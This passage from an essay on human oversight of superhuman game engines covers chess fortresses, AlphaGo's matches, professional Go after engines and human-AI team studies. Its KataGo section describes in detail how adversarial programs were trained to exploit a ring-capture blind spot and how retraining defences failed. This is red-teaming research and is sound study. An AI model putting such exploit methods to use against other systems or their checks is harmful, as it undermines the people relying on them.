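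The researchers then let AlphaZero start some of its practice games from the puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions, and it solved 96% of the Penrose set and 76% of the other. They concluded that the puzzles posed no fundamental obstacle to computers and that AlphaZero had simply not encountered such positions in its own games. After training on some Penrose puzzles, it solved 88% of others from the same mixture, but after training on one Penrose position, it solved only 12% of the variations of a different one.

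People had found a blind spot, and training largely removed it for positions similar to the ones they supplied. The poor result on less similar positions suggests that puzzle composers could keep finding new failures for some time, though such positions rarely arise in ordinary play.

Other engines had similar trouble. In 2021 the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested several versions of Leela on fortresses, and the best of them still failed on some after a million simulations. Programmers have also built Crystal, a version of Stockfish with code for detecting fortresses. Zahavy and colleagues wrote in 2023 that such positions were becoming rarer but that modern engines still misjudged some. Engines have improved since then, so they probably misjudge fewer in 2026.

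Steingrimsson had suggested training a variety of players to solve such puzzles, and Zahavy and colleagues did this without adding a person. They trained ten AlphaZero players within a single neural network. All ten received the usual reward for winning, and nine also received one for placing their pieces differently from the others. The players came to prefer different openings and pawn structures. For each puzzle, all of them searched for a move, and a rule then selected one player's answer from the search results, for example that of the player with the highest evaluation.

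On a set of 200 puzzles that had been difficult for engines over the years, the rule solved about nine percentage points more than the team's strongest player alone. On the other four sets, the gains were small or absent. Often a player on the team had found the solution but the rule selected a different answer, the same difficulty Maia's managers had.

The variety also helped in ordinary games. Zahavy and colleagues played the team against the original AlphaZero from 74 openings. The team's best player was about 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero, and choosing a player for each opening raised the advantage to about 50. Choosing with perfect hindsight would have raised it to 60. The selection rule worked well here because it could use each player's results from hundreds of other games in the same opening, which it could not do with an unfamiliar puzzle.

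## 2016 to 2026: human wins against superhuman Go programs

Go programs overtook the best human players about twenty years after chess engines did, and people have occasionally beaten them since. Lee Sedol won one game against AlphaGo in 2016, the researcher Kellin Pelrine learned to beat KataGo almost every time, and Shin Jin-seo won his 2026 match with a head start. How these wins bear on oversight depends on whether a person found the machine's weakness, whether anyone could exploit it again, and whether it survived retraining.

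### How Go programs choose moves

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. Black moves first, so White receives compensation points called *komi*, usually about 7.5.

AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, and KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, both combine neural networks with search. Given a position, the networks produce a *policy*, which is a probability for each possible next move, and a *value*, which is an estimate of the chance of winning. The program then explores possible continuations one position at a time. Each step of this exploration is a *visit*, so the number of visits per move measures how much the program searches. In a common version of the method, the program decides which move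 to explore next by picking the move $a$ with the highest

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average value found so far after move $a$, $P(a)$ is the move's policy probability, $n(a)$ is its number of visits, $N$ is the number of visits to all moves in the position, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for promising moves that the program has not explored much. Suppose $c$ is 1 and $N$ is 10,000. An unexplored move with a policy probability of 0.1 gets a bonus of 10, so the program tries it straight away. If the probability is 0.0001, the bonus is only 0.01, and the program probably won't try the move unless its initial value is almost as high as the best alternative's. The bonus grows with $N$, so a longer search may still try the move.

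KataGo learns from games against itself. It adjusts its policy towards the moves its search selected and its value estimates towards the results of those games. The 2016 version of AlphaGo learned from human games as well as self-play. Both programs' networks are most reliable in the kinds of positions that appeared in their training games.

### Moves 37 and 78

AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. In game two it played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones. Professionals rarely played this kind of move so far from the edge, because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the edge. DeepMind estimated that a human would play it about once in 10,000 times. Some commentators took it for a mistake, but it worked well with stones elsewhere on the board, and AlphaGo won the game.

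Move 37 was creative in the ordinary sense, since it was both new and useful. The experts saw that it was unusual, but some mistook it for an error. If they had been able to veto AlphaGo's moves, they might well have vetoed a good one.

Lee's win came in game four. He was behind when, at move 78, he wedged a white stone between two black ones near the centre. AlphaGo replied badly. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, reported during the game that AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances had been about 70% at move 79 and had dropped sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo had given a very low probability to a human playing Lee's move, which may explain why its search had not worked out a good reply in advance.

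Players later analysed the position and found replies that would have defeated move 78, which fits Lee's own account. The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, which summarises his memoir, reports that he meant the winning move to make the program miscalculate and would not have played it against a person. He felt he had cheated, played game five normally and lost.

Lee found this weakness without a computer's help, but he caused an error rather than catching one that AlphaGo had already made. He was also wrong about other weaknesses he thought AlphaGo had. In game three he chose an aggressive opening because he expected AlphaGo to play poorly against it, and he lost. He had no reliable way to tell the good idea from the bad one before trying them in a game.

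Nobody showed that Lee's trick could be repeated. Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall* describes his win as AlphaGo's only defeat. A stronger version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0 in 2017. According to Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, then won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee. These results don't prove that retraining had removed the weakness Lee exploited, but DeepMind retired AlphaGo, so outsiders could not keep looking for it.

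### Teams at Wuzhen

AlphaGo played Ke Jie in the Chinese town of Wuzhen in May 2017. Ke lost the first game by only half a point, but that margin is a poor measure of how close he came to winning. AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning rather than its margin, so it would give up points to make a small lead safer.

Two exhibition games at the same event tested whether people could do better in teams. In one, five leading Chinese professionals discussed their moves and played as a single side against AlphaGo, but lost. Pooling judgements helps most when people make independent errors, and these five had studied much the same games and theory. One game is not enough to show whether they shared a blind spot or whether AlphaGo was too strong for any human team.

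In the other game, Gu Li and Lian Xiao each partnered a copy of AlphaGo, alternating moves with it. Lian's side won. Because both sides had the same kind of partner, the result cannot show whether either person improved on AlphaGo. The León chess matches had the same limitation for Kasparov and Anand. Alternating moves also made poor use of human judgement, because neither player could overrule AlphaGo, and AlphaGo had to build on its weaker partner's moves. A more useful experiment would have let a professional veto AlphaGo's moves in a long series of games against AlphaGo alone.

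### A program that beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, the *adversary*, to beat it. The adversary started with a random network and played a long series of games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It differed from ordinary self-play in three ways:

- It learned only from its own moves, because the goal was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.
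- When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary program assumes that its opponent plays as it does.
- It faced early, weak versions of KataGo first. Once it was winning often enough, the researchers moved it on to later versions, and then to versions that searched more.

The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the adversary had no access to its internal weights.

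The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. A Go game ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed before its territory was secure under the scoring rules used for computer Go. The adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

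The researchers repeated the training against the version of KataGo with the passing rule and got a very different adversary. This adversary took about 14% as much compute to train as KataGo did.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Adversary's wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | No | 50 | 82% |
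| 10,000,000 | No | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

The adversary plays Go poorly, and human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large group of stones in a closed ring, usually around a smaller group of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

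Pelrine, a strong Go player and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to do this without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. A human professional with that lead would almost never lose to anyone. He beat both KataGo and another engine, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the method against several more engines.

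The weakness was highly repeatable, but no person discovered it. Enthusiasts and professionals had studied with KataGo since it became public in 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the ring. Attacks that the researchers wrote by hand also did badly against KataGo with the passing rule, although one won almost half its games as White against the version without that rule.

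The program did the searching, but people still contributed a good deal to the discovery by deciding what it should search for. One of the researchers, Michael Dennis, inspired the project by constructing a position that confused KataGo. Unlike most people who use engines, the team asked what would beat KataGo rather than what would be good Go. They then blocked the first trick the program found, which forced it to find something else.

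Pelrine's wins are also better evidence than Lee's that a person can recognise a superhuman machine's mistake. Once players know about the ring, they can see that it is in danger while KataGo still rates its position as winning, and they can confirm this by playing on until the stones are captured. An amateur of modest strength could therefore be a good check on KataGo in these positions. But they hardly ever come up unless someone sets out to create them, so an amateur who only watched KataGo's ordinary games would probably never have had the chance to catch the mistake.

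### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with a ring of stones. By May 2023, a new KataGo network had beaten the original adversary in all 50 test games at just 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against networks that had received this practice. It won 47% of 400 games against the new network at 4,096 visits per move, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

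In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, because a defence that stops only known attacks is of limited use.

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attack's wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice positions (KataGo, December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions (KataGo, December 2023) | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
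| Practice positions (KataGo, May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's own defence was the practice positions, which now included more examples than in 2022. Wu had also added new kinds of ring that online players had found. The new "gift" attack induced KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped it from recapturing.

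For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. After nine rounds, KataGo reliably beat every attacker in the series except the last. An attacker trained separately, with less than 5% as much compute as the defended network, also beat it at 512 visits. That attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, so the defence had made some attacks much harder.

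For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They were testing Wu's suggestion that KataGo's network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, had learned a local method for judging whether stones were safe, and that this method failed on large groups. The new program reached about the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits per move, but an adversary still beat it with a ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play instead, because a program that only faces an opponent with the same flaws may never encounter the positions that would correct them.

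The human insight that a ring of stones can be captured stayed useful longer than any particular attack. Training KataGo against a fixed adversary took little compute and worked well, but KataGo did not learn the general idea. People see only slight differences between the variations and can defend against one about as easily as another. An expert could also carry out several of the new attacks by hand. This is some of the best evidence from games that a human concept can keep exposing a superhuman system's errors after the system is retrained.

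The evidence has limits. Programs, not people, found most of the variations that still worked, using a lot of computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

The newest KataGo network in their tests dates from May 2024, so their results don't show whether the networks of 2025 and 2026 can be beaten with a ring. The earlier pattern suggests that a new adversary might well succeed, but that it would take more effort. KataGo still makes errors. In August 2026 Morse told Lantz that when KataGo misjudges whether a group will live or die, it is usually in a very complicated fight.

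### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin beat KataGo on points without relying on a ring. He played Black with two handicap stones, and KataGo received only half a point of komi. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds per move, whereas KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking.

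| Game | Date | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won by resignation |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points |

Pelrine defeated KataGo years before Shin did, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first person to do so. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, says more carefully that Shin, starting with a two-stone advantage, was the first professional to beat it in an official game.

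#### How Shin protected his lead

In game one, KataGo played a strange move at move 3. Morse recalls Shin explaining afterwards that he took this as a sign that KataGo would try to exploit him rather than play the best moves. This expectation made Shin too defensive. He then tried to make up for it by starting a fight in the centre, and lost.

In game two Shin used a long, complicated opening sequence in one corner, known in Chinese as Mi's flying dagger. To see why this helped, suppose that he starts with a lead of $L$ points and that KataGo gains an average of $g$ points on every move played where the outcome is still open. After $n$ such moves, Shin's final margin is

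$$M = L - gn$$

If Shin starts with a lead of 18.5 points and KataGo gains an average of 0.08 points per move, KataGo gains 20 points over 250 moves and wins by 1.5. If Shin can play 50 of those moves from memory without losing anything, KataGo gains only 16 points and Shin wins by 2.5. The real gain per move varies a lot and is probably largest in fights, but the principle is the same. The sequence settled a large part of the board while Shin still had most of his lead, which left KataGo less room to catch up.

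According to Morse, Shin had memorised the right answers from KataGo, so he did not have to work out this sequence at the board. The engine evaluated the corner as a difficult fight, and its calculations did not allow for an opponent who already knew the solution. Shin still had to survive the rest of the game, and he said afterwards that at one point he had thought he would lose.

He avoided major fights again in game three. Guancha reports that he took secure territory first, attacked at move 80 and turned the resulting influence into more territory. He told 이데일리 that he had played his own Go instead of imitating AI (*AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서*, 2026). This was a real choice for him because professionals now study so closely with engines.

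Shin's strategy is a good example of problem framing. He only needed to lose fewer than about 18 points to KataGo, not outplay it, and he chose positions that made this easier. But he could frame the problem this way only because he started with a lead. The strategy also didn't require him to identify any bad moves by KataGo.

#### What the handicap measures

A handicap match estimates how large a head start makes a contest roughly even. Morse says that FineArt, an engine from the Chinese company Tencent, wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals who have two stones. If Shin had the same 10% chance in each game, his probability of winning at least two out of three would be

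$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028$$

or about 3%. He was therefore probably a good deal better than a typical professional under these conditions. That isn't surprising, because he is the world's best player and had hours to think, whereas the FineArt games allow one minute per move. It is still far from showing that he could win without the stones. Live in the Future quotes Shin himself as saying that beating AI on even terms is currently impossible.

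The winning margins don't give a more precise answer, because points lost with a large lead are not comparable to points lost in an even game. The leader can give up points to keep the position simple, while the engine has to play from positions it already evaluates as losing. If Shin's head start was worth 18.5 points, he lost 14 of them in game two and only 7 in game three. Morse notes that losing 7 points would suggest a close game even without the handicap, but he doesn't believe it would have been close.

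KataGo's settings probably also helped Shin. KataGo has a handicap mode that plays more aggressive moves, which a weaker opponent is unlikely to answer correctly. Its developers trained this mode by having copies with more search play copies with less. Morse says the organisers had turned down some of these features, and he thinks this is probably why KataGo was less aggressive than it should have been. According to Live in the Future, Shin told a Korean newspaper that KataGo was "too perfect" and would not take unlikely gambles when it was behind.

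If Shin is right, he found a weakness in KataGo and exploited it in two consecutive games, though two games are too few to show how reliably the exploit works. The organisers may be able to remove the weakness without retraining KataGo. They have discussed keeping the two stones next year but turning on handicap mode and letting KataGo think during Shin's time. Shin has said he would like to start from a less favourable position.

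## 2017 to 2026: how professional Go players changed after AlphaGo

By 2026, Shin Jin-seo and his rivals had spent nine years learning from engines, so he could treat playing his own Go as a deliberate choice. Learning from engines could make players better or worse at checking them. Players should recognise more of an engine's mistakes as they understand the game better, but they may also adopt some of those mistakes along with the engine's judgements and then fail to notice them.

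### Learning from an engine

Professionals used to learn from books, old games and discussions with each other. AlphaGo did not change this much at first, because players could study its games but could not run the program. They got strong engines they could run in 2017, with a major update to Leela in February and the release of the open-source Leela Zero in October. For any position, these engines show several possible moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and how play might continue.

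*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) compared 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020 with the moves Leela Zero would have chosen. The professionals' moves hardly improved between AlphaGo and Leela Zero, when they had only AlphaGo's games to study, but improved markedly once they could see Leela Zero's evaluations and planned continuations.

Korean men must serve in the military for 18 to 24 months, and players in the army, who had little access to engines, provided a comparison group. Their moves did not improve over the same period. This supports the idea that engines caused other players' improvement, but the soldiers also played at most one tournament a month and had less time to study, so lack of practice may explain part of the difference.

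In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2023), Choi, Kang and colleagues quote Shin Jin-seo on how his training changed. In 2019 he said his new way of learning was to study the win probability of each move. Two years later he said that players used to replay games together and discuss which moves were errors, but that engines had made this "almost meaningless". This is a loss for oversight even if every player gets stronger, because professionals used those discussions to compare judgements they had formed separately.

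### Better moves and earlier departures from precedent

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied a much longer period in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. They analysed 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. According to Scientific American, the modern rules date from 1950. They used only the first 60 moves of each game because their earlier work suggested that players had learned most in that stage.

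For each move, KataGo chose its own move in the same position and estimated the player's chance of winning after either choice. With both chances in per cent, the decision quality index is

$$\text{DQI} = 100 - (W_{\text{KataGo}} - W_{\text{player}})$$

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player scores 97.

To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in their database. If this is move $n$, the novelty index is $60 - n$, so a game that first differs at move 10 scores 50, and one that first differs at move 25 scores 35.

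Decision quality was nearly flat for 66 years and rose sharply after 2016. Novelty had been declining, since a growing database makes it harder to reach a new sequence early, but it jumped after superhuman engines arrived, so players were leaving precedent sooner. The table, derived from the researchers' regression, shows how the quality of moves that broke with precedent changed. Its figures are percentage-point differences from an ordinary move before AI, adjusted for the player and the move number.

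| Type of move | Before AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before AlphaGo, moves that broke with precedent were about 0.6 percentage points worse than those that followed it, and afterwards they were only about 0.1 points worse. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI encouraged players to try new moves and that this improved their decisions, though they leave open whether the novelty caused the improvement. Alternatively, players may have already tested their new moves on an engine at home. In that case they were using the engine to check their own ideas, as in Kasparov's Advanced Chess, and the quality of the new moves is little evidence of whether a player could check the engine.

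Choi and colleagues used Leela Zero to judge the first 30 moves of games from 2015 to 2019 and found a similar improvement. Before Leela's update in February 2017, the average professional move was 2.47 percentage points worse than the engine's choice. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.76 points, or about 30%. Players also made fewer large errors. The 2015 release of Crazy Stone, an earlier program that was much weaker than professionals, brought no such improvement. Extra practice against a computer was evidently not enough, and players needed a stronger program to learn from.

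Both measures treat the engine's judgement as correct, a limitation that matters more for oversight than for the history of Go. A player who correctly rejects a bad KataGo move and plays a better one can lose points. This hardly affects the averages, because the engine is usually right. But professionals who copied every KataGo move, including its mistakes, would score a perfect 100, so rising scores cannot show that players still judge the game independently.

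### The same few corners

Players usually begin in the corners, where they follow *joseki*, standard sequences that generations of players refined until they seemed fair to both sides. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tracked these patterns in professional games from 2003 to 2021. It defined each game's pattern as the first eight alternating moves in the first corner where the players fought.

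Before 2017, the four most common patterns accounted for 8–13% of play each year. Their share then rose to as much as 37%. The pattern that became the most common had hardly appeared before Go engines, but it soon made up 18.7% of play.

Choi and colleagues also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. If pattern $i$ has a share $s_i$ of all play, the index is

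$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

If players used $k$ patterns equally often, the index $H$ would be $1/k$. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is like going from 200 equally common patterns to 20.

The strongest players are the best qualified to challenge an engine, but their openings have converged the most and moved closest to its recommendations. The ten most common patterns of 2021 made up 66.8% of play in the top tenth of the rankings and 52.6% in the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because an engine does not explain its moves, so it takes a strong player to understand them and handle what comes next. Strong players also face opponents who are more likely to punish an inferior opening.

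Novelty and convergence could rise together because they involve different comparisons. The novelty index compares a game with earlier games, while the concentration measures compare games from the same year with each other. If all professionals replace their old patterns with the same few new ones, their games differ more from earlier games and less from each other.

That alone would raise novelty only until the new games filled the database. But a Go board has four corners, and players can combine the patterns differently in each game, so the whole board can be new even when every corner is familiar. With 20 patterns, there are $20^4 = 160{,}000$ ways to fill the corners, even ignoring the order in which players move between them.

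Leading players had mixed feelings. After his 2016 match, Lee Sedol said AlphaGo "made me question human creativity" and that he needed to study more. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the 2023 study, quotes a post Ke Jie wrote at the end of 2016, in which he said the machine had shown "humans are all wrong". He expected people and computers together to take the game to a new level. AI Productivity's *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves* reports that by the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's victory, he was complaining that he enjoyed professional Go less because he kept seeing the same openings. It adds that creative competition has moved to the middle game, where players find it harder to reproduce memorised patterns.

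Players' use of time fits this account. Choi and colleagues found that players spent less time on the standard patterns and more on later moves. Some of the loss of variety in the corners may therefore have freed time for more independent thought elsewhere.

### Do players understand the moves they copy?

Better scores might only mean that players had memorised an engine's moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

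- They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The quality of the remaining moves still rose after 2016.
- They looked at later moves within the first 60. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game contained, so players could hardly have memorised the best move for the whole board. Quality nevertheless rose for moves 21 to 50.
- They examined replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choice, where a memorised sequence should have stopped being useful. These replies improved too.
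- They generated 600,000 moves of an engine playing itself and added them to the database as if they came from before AlphaGo. If players had been copying whole sequences from engines, many of their new moves should no longer have counted as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

They concluded that memorisation could not be the only explanation.

A Go teacher and competitive player disputes this in the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*. The teacher argues that Go players memorise local sequences rather than whole boards, and that these sequences barely affect each other in the opening. The post describes a practice game that by move 7 had reached a position not found in a database of 80,000 games. At move 36, both players were still playing local sequences they had memorised.

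This weakens the evidence on moves 21 to 50, because a new board position does not show that a player has stopped playing memorised moves. It also weakens the other tests. Early in a game, KataGo often rates more than ten moves almost equally, and professionals know many of them. A player can therefore miss KataGo's first choice but still play a move learned from an engine, and can have a memorised reply ready when the opponent does the same. Engine games added to the database may also combine familiar corners in ways that no human game repeats.

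The teacher estimates that a typical tournament game has only five to ten real decisions before move 60, and that these usually matter less than later ones. In the teacher's view, players have copied the engine's openings without learning to play better once they stop copying.

#### What happened later in the game

In a 2021 study that counted each player's moves separately, Shin and colleagues found improvement through each player's 50th move, about move 100 of the game, and none from the 51st to the 140th. The average game in their data lasted 216 moves, so players improved in almost half of it. The post relies on this study but places the end of the improvement at move 60.

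Choi and colleagues also looked beyond the opening. They estimated how much more the younger players improved than the older ones, who probably used engines less. Each row of the table averages over all moves up to that point in the game.

| Moves counted | Younger players' extra improvement (percentage points per move) |
| --- | --- |
| 1–30 | 0.209 |
| 1–60 | 0.183 |
| 1–90 | 0.169 |
| 1–120 | 0.156 |
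| 1–150 | 0.131 |
| 1–180 | 0.053, not statistically significant |

The younger players' extra improvement averaged 0.183 per move over the first 60 moves and 0.156 over the first 120, which implies about 0.13 per move between moves 61 and 120. If it had stopped at move 60, the 120-move average would have been about 0.09. This calculation is rough, and it concerns the difference between two age groups rather than the total improvement. The last two rows are harder to compare with the others because many games had already ended.

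Memorisation alone does not easily explain these results. In the post, the teacher accepts that players cannot rely on memorisation in the later stages, when the local positions become complex and interconnected. But better openings might also lead to positions that are easier to play, so improvement after move 60 does not prove deeper understanding. The 2023 study also fits the objection better than the 2021 study, since it reports improvement for moves 21 to 50 but not for moves 51 to 60. Players probably improved somewhat beyond the openings they could copy, but there is little sign that they improved in the second half of the game.

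One reason may be how often players get feedback on similar positions. Choi and colleagues point out that someone who plays 100 training games against an engine may see much the same opening 100 times but each later position only once.

The measurements may also miss some improvement later in the game. The teacher's computer gives White a 60% chance of winning on an empty board with 7.5 points of komi and 44% with 6.5, so one point can be worth 16 percentage points in an even game. When one side is far ahead, losing a point hardly changes its chances. If better openings now keep games closer for longer, a middle-game mistake of the same size will look worse than it did before 2016. Measuring later errors in points rather than winning chances would largely avoid this problem.

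#### How often players match an engine

People and engines often choose the same move because it is obviously good, so the share of moves that match an engine's first choice doesn't measure copying. The 40% in Shin and colleagues' study covers the first 60 moves of games since 1950, and most of those games predate superhuman engines.

Live in the Future gives a match rate of 37.5% for Shin Jin-seo and an average of 28.5% for professionals. These figures presumably cover whole games, so the lower average does not mean professionals agree with engines less than they used to. Changes over time in the same part of the game are more informative. Choi and colleagues found that after February 2017, younger players' match rate in the first 30 moves rose about three percentage points more than older players'. The difference was smaller when they counted any of the engine's top five moves as a match,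 which suggests that players were learning the engine's first choices.

A low match rate is not evidence of independence either. When ten moves are nearly equal, a player can pick the engine's fourth choice without disagreeing with it. The useful cases for oversight are those in which the player thinks the engine's move is a mistake, and a match rate does not separate these from other mismatches.

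#### Learning concepts from AlphaZero

A chess experiment tested understanding more directly. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero's network that seemed to be missing from human games. Four grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, and then did better on new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

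Because the test positions were new, the grandmasters could not recall the answers. Four people are a small sample, but the result is better evidence than the Go records that experts can learn ideas from a superhuman system. It also fits the finding that Korean professionals improved when they could see an engine's evaluations and plans as well as its moves.

But the grandmasters succeeded by finding AlphaZero's move. The experiment shows that people can learn to evaluate a position as AlphaZero does, which would help them follow its plans and perhaps notice when a move doesn't fit those plans. It did not test whether they could recognise a position in which one of AlphaZero's concepts leads to a mistake. A player who has learned that concept well might make the same mistake.

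### More accurate players with less independent errors

A player can become more accurate but a weaker check on an engine. Suppose an engine chooses a bad move in 20 of 1,000 positions. Before studying with the engine, a player misjudges 200 of the positions, independently of the engine's errors. We would expect the player to share about 4 of the engine's 20 errors and be right about the other 16. After years of study, the player misjudges only 100 positions, but these include 15 of the engine's errors. The player makes half as many errors as before, but could catch at most 5 of the engine's errors instead of about 16.

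| | Before study | After study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positions the player misjudges | 200 | 100 |
| Engine errors the player shares | 4 | 15 |
| Engine errors the player could catch | 16 | 5 |

These numbers are invented. The player in the first column would also wrongly object to many of the engine's good moves. Studying with an engine might reduce those false alarms enough to make the player more useful overall. That depends on how many of the engine's errors players pick up along with its strengths.

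None of the Go studies measured whether professionals learned the engine's errors, but researchers could test this with the studies' data. They could use a much stronger engine, or a far longer search, to find positions in which the Leela Zero of 2018 chose a bad move, then compare how often professionals made the same mistake in similar positions before and after 2017. If the rate rose while players' overall accuracy improved, that would be good evidence that they had learned the mistakes from the engine.

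The ring attack on KataGo provides some indirect evidence. Professionals who studied with KataGo apparently never exploited the ring, probably because they had rarely seen such positions. They may have come to share KataGo's blind spot, but this is less likely, since players who know about the attack can spot the danger. Studying with engines had evidently not replaced players' basic understanding of how stones live and die. Even Shin Jin-seo, with his high match rate, disagrees with KataGo about some moves.

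Convergence also makes a second human opinion less valuable. If two professionals learned the same corner pattern from the same engine, their agreement adds little to the engine's own evaluation. Before 2017, they might have learned different patterns from different teachers, and each would have been more likely to notice the other's mistakes. The problem is worst in the opening, where the strongest players have converged the most.

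Professionals have remained more independent of engines in the middle game, where they cannot rely on memorised sequences. The complicated fights in which KataGo still makes mistakes also tend to arise there. But professionals' play after about move 100 has improved little, while the engines they would be checking have become stronger. They may still have their own reasons for disagreeing with an engine in the middle game, but years of study do not seem to have made them much better at knowing when they are right.

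## 2019 to 2026: experiments with human and AI teams

The Go records show how professionals played after studying with engines, but they do not compare how the same professionals and the same engine perform separately and together. Researchers outside games have run this comparison many times, with doctors, students and paid online workers.

### The three-arm design

A full experiment has three arms, or conditions: people working alone, the AI working alone, and the two working together. In the third arm, the person usually sees the AI's answer and then makes the final decision. Without the AI-only arm, people can look useful even when the AI would have done better alone.

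This happened with the fake hotel reviews that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, where the AI scored 73% alone and the team only 69%. If, in every 100 reviews, people corrected $c$ of the AI's errors and overturned $s$ of its right answers, then

$$73 + c - s = 69$$

so $s = c + 4$. However many errors people corrected, they spoiled four more right answers than that.

The figures also provide no evidence that people knew when to overrule the AI. If they had accepted its answer on a random fraction $f$ of the reviews and used their own unaided judgement, which was right 55% of the time, on the rest, their expected accuracy would have been $73f + 55(1-f)$ per cent. Setting $f$ to about 0.78 gives 69%, the accuracy they actually achieved, so they could have expected to do as well by ignoring the AI on a random 22% of the reviews.

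In the bird task, by contrast, randomly mixing human and AI answers could not have exceeded the 81% that people scored alone. The team scored 90%, so the participants must have used the AI's answers selectively.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept 74 papers that reported all three arms. These papers contained 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many experiments had several conditions. To compare tasks with different scoring, they used Hedges' $g$:

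$$g = J\,\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{team}} - \bar{x}_{\text{baseline}}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is an average score, $s$ is the standard deviation, and $J$ is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Comparison | Effect sizes | $g$ | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team against people alone | 370 | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
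| Team against the better partner | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| – people stronger alone | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.64 means that the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But on average, the teams did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

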